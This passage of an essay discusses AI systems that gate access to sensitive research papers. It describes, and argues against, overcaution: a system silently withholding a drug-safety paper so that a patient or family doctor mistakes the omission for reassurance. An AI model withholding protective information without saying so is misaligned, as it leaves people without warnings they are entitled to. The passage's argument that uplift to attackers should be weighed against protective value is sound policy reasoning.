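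It can be hard to notice that a system has wrongly withheld a paper. A scientist whose protein-design task fails knows that something is missing and can apply for access. But a patient or family doctor who asks a general question about a medicine may not know that a warning exists. If the system leaves out the relevant paper without saying so, they may take the answer as reassurance.

A better rule would also depend on what the answer would let the user do. "Do not take these two drugs together" protects people and gives very little help to an attacker, while detailed instructions for producing a poison help an attacker far more than they protect anyone. A system could therefore state a warning and name the people at risk, even if it reserved some of the paper's details for vetted researchers. Some cases would still be difficult, such as a report whose warning is useful only if it includes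 the harmful dose.
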